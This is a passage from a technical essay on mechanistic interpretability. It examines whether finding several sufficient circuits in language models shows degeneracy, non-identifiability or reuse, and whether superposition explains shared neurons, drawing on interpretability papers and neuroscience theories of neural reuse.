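Finding two circuits that are each enough for a behaviour does not show that the network has two mechanisms for it. Suppose the right answer to a question starts 4.5 points behind its only rival, and ten components each add 1 point to its score, so that it wins by 5.5 points. Any five components are enough to put it ahead and no four are, so the task has 252 circuits with no unnecessary components, and each shares nothing with the circuit made of the other five. All 252 are parts of one mechanism, which adds up the ten contributions, so it would be misleading to count them as 252 ways of doing the task.

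The number is so large because the test depends only on which answer comes first. If a circuit also had to reproduce the full network's margin of 5.5 points, only the complete set of ten would pass.

If the ten components are not copies of one another, the 252 circuits meet all three conditions for degeneracy. Meeting them shows only that there are several circuits, so a claim that there are several mechanisms needs further evidence that the circuits work separately.

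### Four things a researcher may find several of

| Finding | What there are several of | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Degeneracy within a network | Mechanisms | The behaviour they produce |
| Non-identifiability | Explanations that pass the same tests | The network they describe |
| Parameter degeneracy | Settings of the weights | The function they compute |
| Solution diversity | Separately trained networks that work differently | The task they have learned |

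Parameter degeneracy is the easiest to set apart. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a network degenerate if many choices of its weights implement the same function. An attention head, for example, reads from each position through one matrix, W_V, and writes its output through another, W_O, but only the product of the two affects what the network does. Doubling every number in W_V and halving every number in W_O leaves the output exactly as it was. More generally, for any invertible matrix M,

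(W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V

If the head's internal vectors have 64 entries, M has 4,096 numbers that one can choose almost freely. Changing them leaves the network's heads and connections the same, and ablating any head has the same effect as before, so this freedom is not evidence of a second circuit.

Other kinds of parameter degeneracy do reflect something about the parts. If one neuron's activation is a and another's is always 2a, then a third neuron that receives them with weights w₁ and w₂ gets an input of (w₁ + 2w₂)a from the pair. Any two weights with the same value of w₁ + 2w₂ produce the same input, because the first two neurons carry the same information.

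Bushnaq and colleagues measure this freedom by how fast the volume V(ε) of weight settings with a loss below ε shrinks as ε falls. They define the effective number of parameters as

N_eff(ε) = 2ε × d log V(ε)/dε

If the loss grows with the square of each of k parameters and does not depend on the rest, V is proportional to ε^(k/2), and N_eff is k. The loss here is the average squared difference from the original network's outputs, so a loss of zero means the same outputs on every training example. The training loss would not guarantee this, because two networks can have the same training loss but make mistakes on different inputs.

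Solution diversity concerns differences between networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, varying only the random seed. Seven learned both rules almost perfectly. In six of those seven, one rule depended on the attention heads in the last three layers and the other on the MLPs in those layers. The seventh was just as accurate but did not pass the test for this division. Each of the seven might still have only one mechanism per rule. Different components can also carry out the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits through the training of several Pythia language models and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the components changed.

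### Counting every explanation of a small network

Non-identifiability is harder to distinguish from degeneracy, because both can appear as several circuits in one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied non-identifiability in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

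They tried two strategies. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its neurons as logic gates. The second starts with an algorithm, such as a particular combination of AND and OR gates, and looks for the neurons that carry out each step. An *interchange intervention* tests a proposed match by changing the value of a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the neurons, and checking whether the two outputs still agree. Each strategy has two places where the answer may not be unique, which gives four kinds of non-identifiability.

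| Question | Answers for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | 85 circuits without errors |
| Which gates does a given circuit consist of? | 535.8 interpretations on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the two algorithms tested fit perfectly |
| Where does it carry out a given algorithm? | Several places, with 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

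One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", or as an AND gate if only 2 does. Each reading also has to fit the later neurons, but often more than one does. These readings describe the same neurons and connections, so this is not degeneracy.

The 85 circuits are closer to degeneracy but still not the same thing, because Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that made no errors, even if it had unnecessary parts. A single circuit with three optional, harmless connections would be counted eight times.

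They call two explanations incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Two explanations that are incompatible in this sense can both be true. The toy network could complete "Nobel Peace" either by copying with P or from memory with Q, so an explanation that mentions only P is incompatible with one that mentions only Q. Incompatible explanations may therefore mean that the network has two mechanisms, or that the tests are too weak to distinguish between two descriptions.

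As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the larger experiments only included circuits that omit at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

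By contrast, training the network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, after which the number levelled off. Large language models learn many tasks, so their training may reduce the number of explanations while their size increases it. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers were only three neurons wide, though, so the result is weak evidence about wide ones. The researchers acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

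### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

In GPT-2, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find circuits that differ as much as possible. Their search gives every connection between components a score between 0 and 1, and adjusts the scores until a small set of connections performs the task. It also rewards sets whose removal stops the behaviour. After the first search, they add a penalty for reusing connections:

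overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × Σ p_e, summed over the connections already chosen

where p_e is the score of connection e and |E| is the number of candidates. To test a circuit, they set everything that passes along the other connections to zero. They call a subgraph that still works under this condition a sheaf.

For the indirect-object task, two searches found circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. Both circuits gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every sentence. They share 96 connections, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of accurate circuits had IoUs between 5% and 11%.

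Circuits A and B differ much less in their components than in their connections. A uses 68% of the components and B uses 73%, and their IoU is 64%. Random choices would give about 54%, so the overlap mainly reflects that both circuits use most of the network. Merullo and colleagues compared circuits by counting shared components, though they did not claim to have fully solved the problem of measuring similarity. A comparison like theirs would miss most of the difference between A and B. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) contains a milder example. For sentences that mention the right name two or three times, the circuit includes every head and connection of the original indirect-object circuit but adds 10 or 20 connections.

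Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike the backups in the Hydra effect. Their ablations raise a doubt about this. When they removed A from the full network, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections remained. If B were an alternative to A, as Q is to P in the toy network, the network should still have been able to do the task using B.

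One explanation is that both circuits need some of the 96 shared connections. Another is that other components interfere with B unless the rest of the network is inactive. Either would mean that A and B are not independent alternatives in the way P and Q are. Removing only the connections of A that B doesn't use would distinguish the two explanations. If the network still succeeded, losing the shared connections would have caused the original failure, and if it failed, interference would have.

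### A common core after all?

The circuits found in 20 searches with the penalty had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one of them. These 11 look like a small common core, because they get more than 90% of the sentences right by themselves, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common. Chen and colleagues, however, see the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

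Three of the 11 connections are enough for 86.7%. They lead from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit probably solves the task differently from the full network. It has no connection to the parts of the head that determine where it attends, so the head should attend equally to all the words so far. Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the score of names it attends to. It would therefore lower the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other name's, and the correct name would score higher simply because it occurs less often.

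Without the three connections, the circuits from the earlier searches averaged 52%, and new searches that could not use these connections found no accurate circuit for the whole task. Such searches did succeed when Chen and colleagues used only sentences with one order of names. They infer that the core seems indispensable only because the task combines the two orders. But when the order is fixed, the right answer is always the first name or always the second. A circuit could then succeed by preferring a position, which is a different and easier task than working out which name the sentence repeats.

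They also removed the three connections from the full network. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the three form a chain, so removing one should break it as thoroughly as removing two.

Part of the variety among circuits arises because the test is easy to pass, as in the example with ten components. Chen and colleagues tried another search method with two requirements. The least similar pair of circuits had an IoU of 6% when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

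Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. They assume that each connection adds roughly a fixed amount to the scores on each test prompt, whichever other connections are present, and round the results to multiples of δ. If B is the largest possible contribution of one connection and D is the total number of scores across all prompts, circuits with s connections can produce at most

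K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

different rounded results. If there are more than K such circuits, at least two must have nearly the same effect. With a stronger version of this condition, two of them must also have little overlap.

The condition is hard to meet because K grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 Small has 12 × 13 = 156 connections, so there are fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. K is at least 2^D, so the argument fails once D reaches 156, as it does with two scores on each of 78 prompts. The experiments use a much more detailed graph, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it. The argument also shows only that two circuits resemble each other, which they could do by failing in the same way. It is a separate assumption that they match the full network.

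### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many different circuits for one behaviour, but concluded that the circuits implement the same computation. (The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu.) They studied copying. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurs in the training data, and added a control condition that mixes the bands. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

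Circuits for the same band differed almost as much as circuits for different bands. In the largest model, the average IoU was 0.385 for same-band pairs and 0.366 for different-band pairs. The gap between these averages was statistically reliable but small, ranging from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models.

To find out whether the differences matter, they started with the strict core, the connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured

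transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, 81%. The same number of random connections added only 1 to 3 points. If the added connections did something special for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. The circuits look specialised, but their differences don't correspond to different computations, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call *phantom specialisation*.

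The strict core recovers between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

More than one mechanism could also produce this result. Suppose a network had two routes to the answer with no parts in common, and each search found one of them. With five conditions, at least three searches would find the same route, so the majority core would contain that route and recover all of the accuracy. The strict core would be empty unless all five searches found the same route. The weak strict core in the largest model could therefore reflect several routes, although noise in the search could also explain it.

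Transfer can't settle the question either. High transfer is evidence against specialisation, where different mechanisms handle different inputs, but we would expect it under degeneracy. If two mechanisms are each sufficient for the whole behaviour, each should work for both rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, at the position where the model predicts the next word. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the transplanted activation at least 94% of the time. But these results come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in the network (layer 23 of 24 in the model with 410 million parameters). By then the activation may already contain the answer, so a successful swap shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for each band, but doesn't show that the model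 computes the answer in the same way.

According to the paper's discussion, the circuits could vary because the search is unstable, because several minimal subgraphs pass the same test, or because the model has several independent pathways. The paper reports direct support for the first two explanations and states that only ablating several circuits could provide specific evidence for the third. "One mechanism" in the title is therefore a stronger claim than the experiments support.

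### Testing connections or whole components

The way researchers test a circuit can hide differences like these. In an *edge-level* test, only the connections in the circuit carry their normal activations. In a *source-level* test, if any of a component's outgoing connections is in the circuit, all of them carry their normal activations. If a head has 50 outgoing connections and only one is in the circuit, an edge-level test keeps that one and a source-level test keeps all 50.

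For the strict core, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracies between 12% and 62% at edge level, and between 51% and 99% at source level. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, so a source-level test could make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. The difference is so large partly because the strict core leaves out much of what the task needs. A circuit with 88% accuracy at edge level, the average for the largest model, could gain at most 12 points from a source-level test.

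Circuits A and B in GPT-2 would look far more alike at source level than at edge level, because they use many of the same components. An edge-level test distinguishes them, but it can't show whether their different connections amount to different mechanisms.

### Can the method detect real differences?

Finding no specialisation is informative only if the method can detect it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same analysis on six of the small transformers with two rules. The first word of each prompt is a cue for which rule to use. Under one rule, the network has to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the last word. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the last word in a table it memorised during training.

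Circuits for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an average IoU of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when each has its own inputs.

However, two prompts that are identical apart from the cue can have different correct answers, so each cue sets its own task. The control therefore shows that the method can distinguish mechanisms that perform different tasks, but not that it could find two mechanisms for the same task, which degeneracy requires. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note that the control uses small networks built for the purpose and may not represent competition between mechanisms in a pretrained model.

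The main result is also limited to one family of models and to differences in word frequency. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement found similar transfer but did not repeat the swaps. The search keeps or removes each connection for the whole prompt, so it would miss bands that use the same connection at different positions. It could also easily miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

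### How to tell the readings apart

Ablating two circuits separately and together is a natural first test, but it can't distinguish two independent mechanisms from ten components that simply add their contributions. In both cases, the behaviour should survive the loss of either circuit but not of both. A researcher can separate the cases by removing one component from each circuit. If circuits A and B each have five components, the comparison is between two chains, in which every link is necessary, and the ten contributions from the start of this section.

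| Removed | Two separate chains | Ten added contributions |
|---|---|---|
| All of A | succeeds | succeeds |
| All of B | succeeds | succeeds |
| All of A and all of B | fails | fails |
| One component of A and one of B | fails | succeeds |

In the last row, both chains are broken, but the right answer still has eight points in its favour, more than the 4.5 it needs. Real circuits will often fall between these extremes, so it would help to repeat the test with several choices of components.

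Interchange interventions are more informative in the middle of a computation than at the end. If circuits A and B both compute which name the sentence repeats, a researcher could copy that intermediate result from A into the corresponding place in B. If B then behaves as predicted, the two circuits share at least that step. A failure is harder to interpret, because the circuits might represent the same information in different forms.

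Another test uses inputs for which the proposed mechanisms should give different answers. In the toy network, P and Q both complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" if the text has already mentioned the prize. If it has mentioned only the "Nobel Peace Committee", P favours "Committee", whereas Q still favours "Prize". Ablating P should then move the answer towards "Prize", and ablating Q should move it towards "Committee". We would have no reason to expect these opposite effects if P and Q were two descriptions of a single mechanism. This test also avoids the weakness of accuracy as a measure, because it predicts which wrong answer should appear.

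The search might assemble a circuit that the network never uses as a unit, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,158 connections from 32,500. As a further control, a researcher could run the same search for a rule that the full network doesn't follow, such as choosing the repeated name in the indirect-object task. If the search found equally small and accurate circuits for that rule, finding a circuit would be poor evidence that the network contains a corresponding mechanism.

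## Does superposition explain reuse or degeneracy?

In superposition, a network that is short of dimensions represents extra features by giving them overlapping directions. The argument that superposition explains neither component reuse nor degeneracy has three premises, one each about superposition, reuse and degeneracy. It rejects the similar explanation of reuse, that one circuit serves several tasks because the network has no room for more circuits.

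### The argument from scarcity

Superposition lets a network represent more features, but they interfere with one another. Interference is lowest between features that rarely occur together, so these should share dimensions, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Features that always occur together are poorly suited to sharing. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, when there is room for only one of two such features, a and b, the network stores the combination (a + b)/√2 and loses the difference between them.

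In reuse, tasks that need the same operation share a component. A network could benefit from this even with unlimited neurons, because training on one task would also improve the operation for the others. Sharing need not cause interference, since a head that copies words in novels can do the same thing in computer code.

A degenerate network uses more structure for a behaviour than the behaviour needs. If neurons are scarce, deleting one of two circuits that are each sufficient on their own would free neurons for other features without losing the behaviour. A shortage of neurons should therefore make degeneracy rarer.

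The premise about reuse doesn't rule out that a shortage of room also encourages reuse, since one adder takes up less room than two. But if the shortage leads a network both to store its features in superposition and to merge its adders, then the shortage is a common cause of both, and superposition does not explain the merged adder.

### What each account predicts

The predictions in this table are derivations from the premises, not experimental results.

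| Change | Sharing due to superposition | Sharing due to reuse | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer becomes wider | falls | stays | stays or grows |
| Two features or tasks occur together more often | falls between those two | stays, if one circuit can handle both at once | stays |
| Two tasks stop needing the same step | stays | ends for that step | stays |

Researchers have tested only parts of this account. Polysemanticity fell when Kong and colleagues split neurons, but superposition and chance collisions both predict this. The evidence on reuse is inconclusive. Merullo and colleagues found that two tasks shared heads in GPT-2 Medium, but this overlap disappeared among the most important heads of the larger GPT-2 XL. That seems to count against the account, since it would suggest that networks share heads only when they have too few. However, some of XL's heads still did the same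 work in both tasks, and the models differ in depth as well as width. On degeneracy, Méloux and colleagues found far more valid explanations in wider toy networks, but many of these may describe the same mechanism.

Making two tasks occur together is a weaker test than it seems, because a feedforward network with one adder can't add two pairs of numbers at once. It might need two adders for simultaneous tasks even if it would otherwise reuse one. This could explain why the feedforward network of Csordás and colleagues had two adders, but not why their recurrent network did, since it received the pairs one after the other.

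The best way to distinguish reuse from superposition would be to remove a step that two tasks share. One could train networks on two tasks that both require addition, then replace the addition in one task with another operation while keeping the frequency of each task the same. If the tasks overlap in the adder because they reuse it, the overlap should disappear, whereas superposition gives no reason to expect a change.

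The closest evidence comes from comparing tasks that are already related or unrelated. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, first from attention heads and whole MLP layers and then from single MLP neurons. The circuits of heads and layers overlapped heavily whether or not the tasks were related. With one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Neuron-level circuits overlapped only between closely related tasks.

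The overlap in whole layers is weak evidence of reuse, because an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons and two tasks can use different ones. The neuron result fits reuse better, since related tasks are the most likely to need the same operation. It may also count against superposition, which should make unrelated tasks share neurons, but that depends on how a network would compute in superposition.

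### Computing with shared neurons

The strongest objection to the scarcity argument is that it is based on how a network stores features in superposition, but a network also has to compute with them. If many computations can share neurons, as many features can share dimensions, superposition could explain why the same neurons serve many tasks.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a network that has to detect every pair of features that are present together. With m features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and so outputs 1 only if both features are present. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random set of features:

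activation = ReLU(number of connected features present − 1)

The network computes whether A and B are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are three such neurons, one also connected to C, one to D and one to E.

| Features present | Neuron reading A, B, C | Neuron reading A, B, D | Neuron reading A, B, E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
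| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last average should be 0. If there were 100 neurons and only one was connected to C, the error would be 0.01. The neuron that reads A, B and C also helps detect the pairs A–C and B–C, and a neuron with 20 connections would help detect 190 pairs, which don't need to have anything in common.

If at most a fixed number of the m features are present at once, the required width grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. It grows roughly as √m when the features are in superposition, and as a power of log m when each has its own input. However, these growth rates describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the factor (log₂ m)⁸ in the second case is about 25 billion. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion neurons, so if the constants were at least 1, the required width would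 be at most 20 times smaller.

The construction shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training finds them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over that question. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features, and the network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the target outputs and found that it disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the unmixed task. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, each feature used 5 to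 7 neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. Training can therefore find a shared code, but whether it does depends on the loss.

### Packing whole circuits into one network

In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel extend the idea from pairs of features to arbitrary small networks. Suppose a large network has D neurons per layer, and there are T small circuits with d neurons per layer each, where Td is greater than D. The large network can still run all the circuits if only a few, z, are active on any one input. Earlier, in *Superposition of many models into one* (2019), Cheung and colleagues had stored several models in one set of weights and retrieved them individually.

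Bushnaq and Mendel's original error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the noise grew too quickly. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the 2025 sequel, corrects it with a revised construction:

1. Assign each neuron of each small circuit to S neurons in the large layer, so that no two circuit neurons have more than one large neuron in common.
2. Set the weights of the large layer by adding up the weights of all the circuits.
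3. Recover the value of a circuit neuron by averaging its S large neurons.
4. Shuffle the assignment from layer to layer, so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with one another.

The second step amounts to

W = Σ E_t w_t U_t, summed over all T circuits

where w_t contains the weights of circuit t, U_t averages the circuit's values from the previous layer, and E_t spreads the results over its neurons in the next.

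There are two main sources of error. The first is overlap: an active circuit changes neurons that it shares with other circuits. For signals of about size 1, the resulting error is typically about

√(zd/D)

The second appears from layer 2 onwards. An idle circuit has no activations of its own, but its weights are still part of W. Stray signals that leak into idle circuits pass through those weights and return to the active circuits as noise. By layer l, this error is about

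√((l − 1)zTd²/D²)

and it depends on the total number of circuits, T, because any idle circuit can pass on noise. The construction limits this by requiring idle circuits to ignore small inputs, so that their ReLUs output zero. A third error, from ReLUs that switch on or off at the wrong time, is negligible in the calculation.

To keep even the worst errors small, the number of circuits can be at most about

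T_max ≈ D²/(z²d²)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the number of circuits, whereas the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width. Doubling the number of circuits that are active together cuts the capacity to a quarter. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a related limit. For certain families of tasks with n outputs, a network of fixed depth and precision needs at least about √n neurons to compute the outputs, but only about log n dimensions to store them.

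The formula also shows that superposition lets the circuits share neurons, but that each circuit still needs its own portion of the weights. A layer of the large network has D² weights and a layer of each circuit has d², so D²/d² circuits would use up all the weights.

A hand-coded test in *Rotations in Superposition* shows how far real networks may be from this limit. It packs 557 circuits, each with four neurons per layer, into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Without sharing, the circuits would need 2,228 neurons per layer. Each circuit carries an on/off signal and, when on, rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing for four of the five rotations. With three active, at least one of the 557 circuits failed at the first rotation. Once the noise is large enough to switch on inactive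 circuits, they produce more noise, which switches on others.

One of the post's authors says in its discussion that the error predictions hold when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit into 1,000 neurons without sharing. If the same threshold held for a network ten times as wide, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a different, noise-free construction, but only for one active circuit at a time.

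### Sharing units without sharing an operation

As the objection says, superposition can make one set of neurons take part in many tasks. In the rotation network, each circuit uses 24 neurons per layer (four circuit neurons with six copies each), so the average neuron takes part in about 13 circuits. But the neurons that carry the vectors do not perform a common operation for those circuits. One circuit may rotate its vector by 20° and another by 130°, and the same neuron receives a different weighted sum for each. Across all 13 circuits, the neuron's only common operation is applying a ReLU to a sum, as every neuron in the network does. The circuits share neurons, but this is not component reuse under the distinction between working and use.

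The on/off signal is a harder case because every circuit processes it in the same way, so a neuron that carries it for 13 circuits performs the same operation for all of them. Superposition explains why the circuits share the neuron, but not why they share the operation. The construction assigns neurons without regard to what the circuits compute, so the overlap would be the same if half of them processed the signal differently. The circuits share the operation because they were all designed to include the same step. In a trained network, a shared operation would need its own explanation, such as a similarity between the tasks.

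One can often tell the two kinds of sharing apart by their weights. A reused circuit applies the same weights in every task. Circuits in superposition have separate weights even where they use the same neuron, and two circuits can share a connection only if they share the neurons at both ends of it. This supports Csordás and colleagues' decision to compare weights rather than units. Much of the evidence for reuse comes from attention heads, however, and the constructions contain none, so they do not show what superposition among heads would look like.

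Counting shared neurons for a few pairs of tasks can miss superposition. In the rotation network, only about 13% of pairs of circuits share any neurons in a given layer, and the average pair shares about half a neuron out of 24. A researcher who compared six circuits would find almost no overlap and might conclude that each had its own neurons. The lack of overlap that Li and Subramani found between unrelated tasks is therefore compatible with extensive superposition. The greater overlap between related tasks is still evidence for reuse, because superposition gives no reason to expect related tasks to share more neurons than unrelated ones.

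Superposition could also produce the opposite pattern. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference. But *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a network that learned to detect pairs of features with a dense solution, in which every neuron is useful for every output, so any two outputs would share 100% of their neurons. *Circuits in Superposition 2* suggests that networks with one computational layer can use dense solutions because they don't have to remove noise from earlier layers. It also mentions preliminary experiments in which one-layer networks learned dense connections but switched to sparse ones when their inputs were noisy.

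Reuse may reduce the need for superposition. The capacity formula assumes that the circuits are unrelated, so that each needs its own weights, but if two tasks share an operation, the network needs to store it only once. *Rotations in Superposition* speculates that language models memorise so many facts partly in this way. For example, one general circuit for phrases ending in "Paris" could complete both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is". One of its authors adds that, in very early results, the number of simple circuit pieces in models like GPT-2 Small rarely seems to exceed the number of neurons in a layer. If that holds up, such models have less superposed computation than the theory allows, and reuse could be part of the reason. However, errors in similar circuits can add up systematically instead of cancelling.

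### Spare copies that look like degeneracy

The constructions depend on spare structure, so the premise about degeneracy, that a shortage of neurons leaves no room for such structure, needs revising. If only one neuron in the large network represented each circuit neuron, another circuit could corrupt its value completely. With six copies, one corrupted copy changes the average by only a sixth as much. Superposition can therefore lead a network to use several neurons for a value that one neuron could carry if no other circuit used that neuron.

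These copies can make a network robust to ablation. In a simplified version of the rotation network's on/off signal, the average of six neurons is 1 when a circuit is on. The next layer outputs 0 if the average is below 0.25 and 1 if it is above 0.75, and its output rises linearly from 0 to 1 in between.

| Neurons ablated | Average | Output of the next layer | Output one layer later |
|---|---|---|---|
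| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

Any four of the six neurons are enough to keep the signal on, so there are 15 minimal sufficient sets. When one or two neurons are removed, the rest do exactly what they did before, and the next layer rounds the result. A researcher who saw the signal recover could wrongly suspect that a backup had taken over. The six neurons are redundant, because they receive the same input from the circuit with the same weights.

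Polysemanticity can disguise this redundancy. Each of the six neurons also serves a different set of other circuits, so an input that activates one of those circuits can change one neuron without affecting the other five. A test that counts two parts as structurally different if any input makes them behave differently would then classify the copies as degenerate. To avoid this mistake, a researcher would have to compare the neurons on inputs where the other circuits are idle, or compare only the weights that belong to the circuit in question.

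We don't know how much of the robustness in trained language models comes from such copies. Averaging over copies would not explain backup heads, whose own outputs change after an ablation. Copies could also arise for reasons other than superposition. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer designed to make its logical operations readable still builds each conjunction of features redundantly. A training penalty that discouraged units from duplicating one another made them easier to edit separately, but did not concentrate a concept in fewer units.

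Spreading a value over several neurons protects it against the loss of a few of them, but not against an input designed to exploit its overlap with other values. When superposition formed in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. If such a change made a whole circuit give the wrong answer, extra copies of the circuit would not help, because they would all receive the same altered input. A second circuit that relied on different information could still give the right answer.

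## Which brain findings are precedents for which relation

Neuroscientists had theories of reuse and degeneracy years before anyone searched for circuits in language models, and researchers now cite those theories as precedents for what they find in artificial networks. Neuroscience offers much less on polysemanticity, and the nearest counterpart, mixed selectivity, is a different phenomenon.

The precedents also differ in scale. Some studies record single neurons, while others measure regions that contain millions of them. A region can take part in many tasks even if each of its neurons takes part in only one.

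### Regions that serve many kinds of task

The main precedent for component reuse is the theory in Anderson's *Neural reuse* (2010), which holds that brain circuits that serve one purpose commonly acquire others, often without losing the first. A circuit may need little internal change to take on a new use, only new connections to other circuits. Broca's area, for example, is best known for its role in language, but it is also active when people prepare movements or recognise other people's actions.

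Anderson argues that evolution would often favour putting existing circuits to new uses over building new ones. He derives three predictions:

1. A typical region should support tasks of many kinds.
2. Regions that evolved earlier should have more uses, because they have been available for longer.
3. Abilities that evolved later should draw on more scattered regions, because useful circuits already existed in many places.

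To test the first prediction, he reviewed 1,469 experiments that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each experiment subtracted activity during a control task from activity during the task of interest. The tasks fell into eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics, and a typical region was active in nine of them. The pattern was the same when he divided the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions.

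The figure of nine depends on how often a region must be active before a domain counts. Each domain had about 134 experiments on average. If activity in one experiment were enough, a region with a 1% chance of a false positive in each experiment would seem to serve about eight of the eleven domains by luck.

The subtraction is another weak point. Anderson relies on it to show that a region supports the function under study, and not just something that most tasks involve, such as looking at a screen. But *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price's retrospective on two decades of brain imaging, calls this reading of a subtraction an early misconception. This reading assumes that adding a process to a task leaves the existing processes unchanged. If naming a picture makes people look at it more closely, a visual region will be more active during naming even though it does none of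 the naming.

Support for the other two predictions is modest. Anderson treated regions nearer the back of the brain as older, which he calls an oversimplification. The correlation between how far forward a region lies and the number of domains in which it is active was −0.31, so position accounts for about 10% of the variation. Still, the traditional view implies the opposite, because it treats the visual areas at the back as among the most specialised. Of all the domains, language used the most scattered regions and attention the least.

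Even a region that is active in nine domains might do something different in each. Anderson's argument that it performs the same operation in all of them is indirect. Long connections take more material and energy, so if any circuit could easily learn any operation, the brain could build each new ability out of neighbouring circuits. Since it doesn't, something about each circuit must limit what it can do. This is a reasonable argument that circuits have lasting biases, but it doesn't identify any region's operation. Language might also be spread across the brain simply because it involves hearing, seeing and moving. None of this evidence is as specific as the transplants in Llama-3.1-8B, where a sum taken from ordinary arithmetic produced the predicted month.

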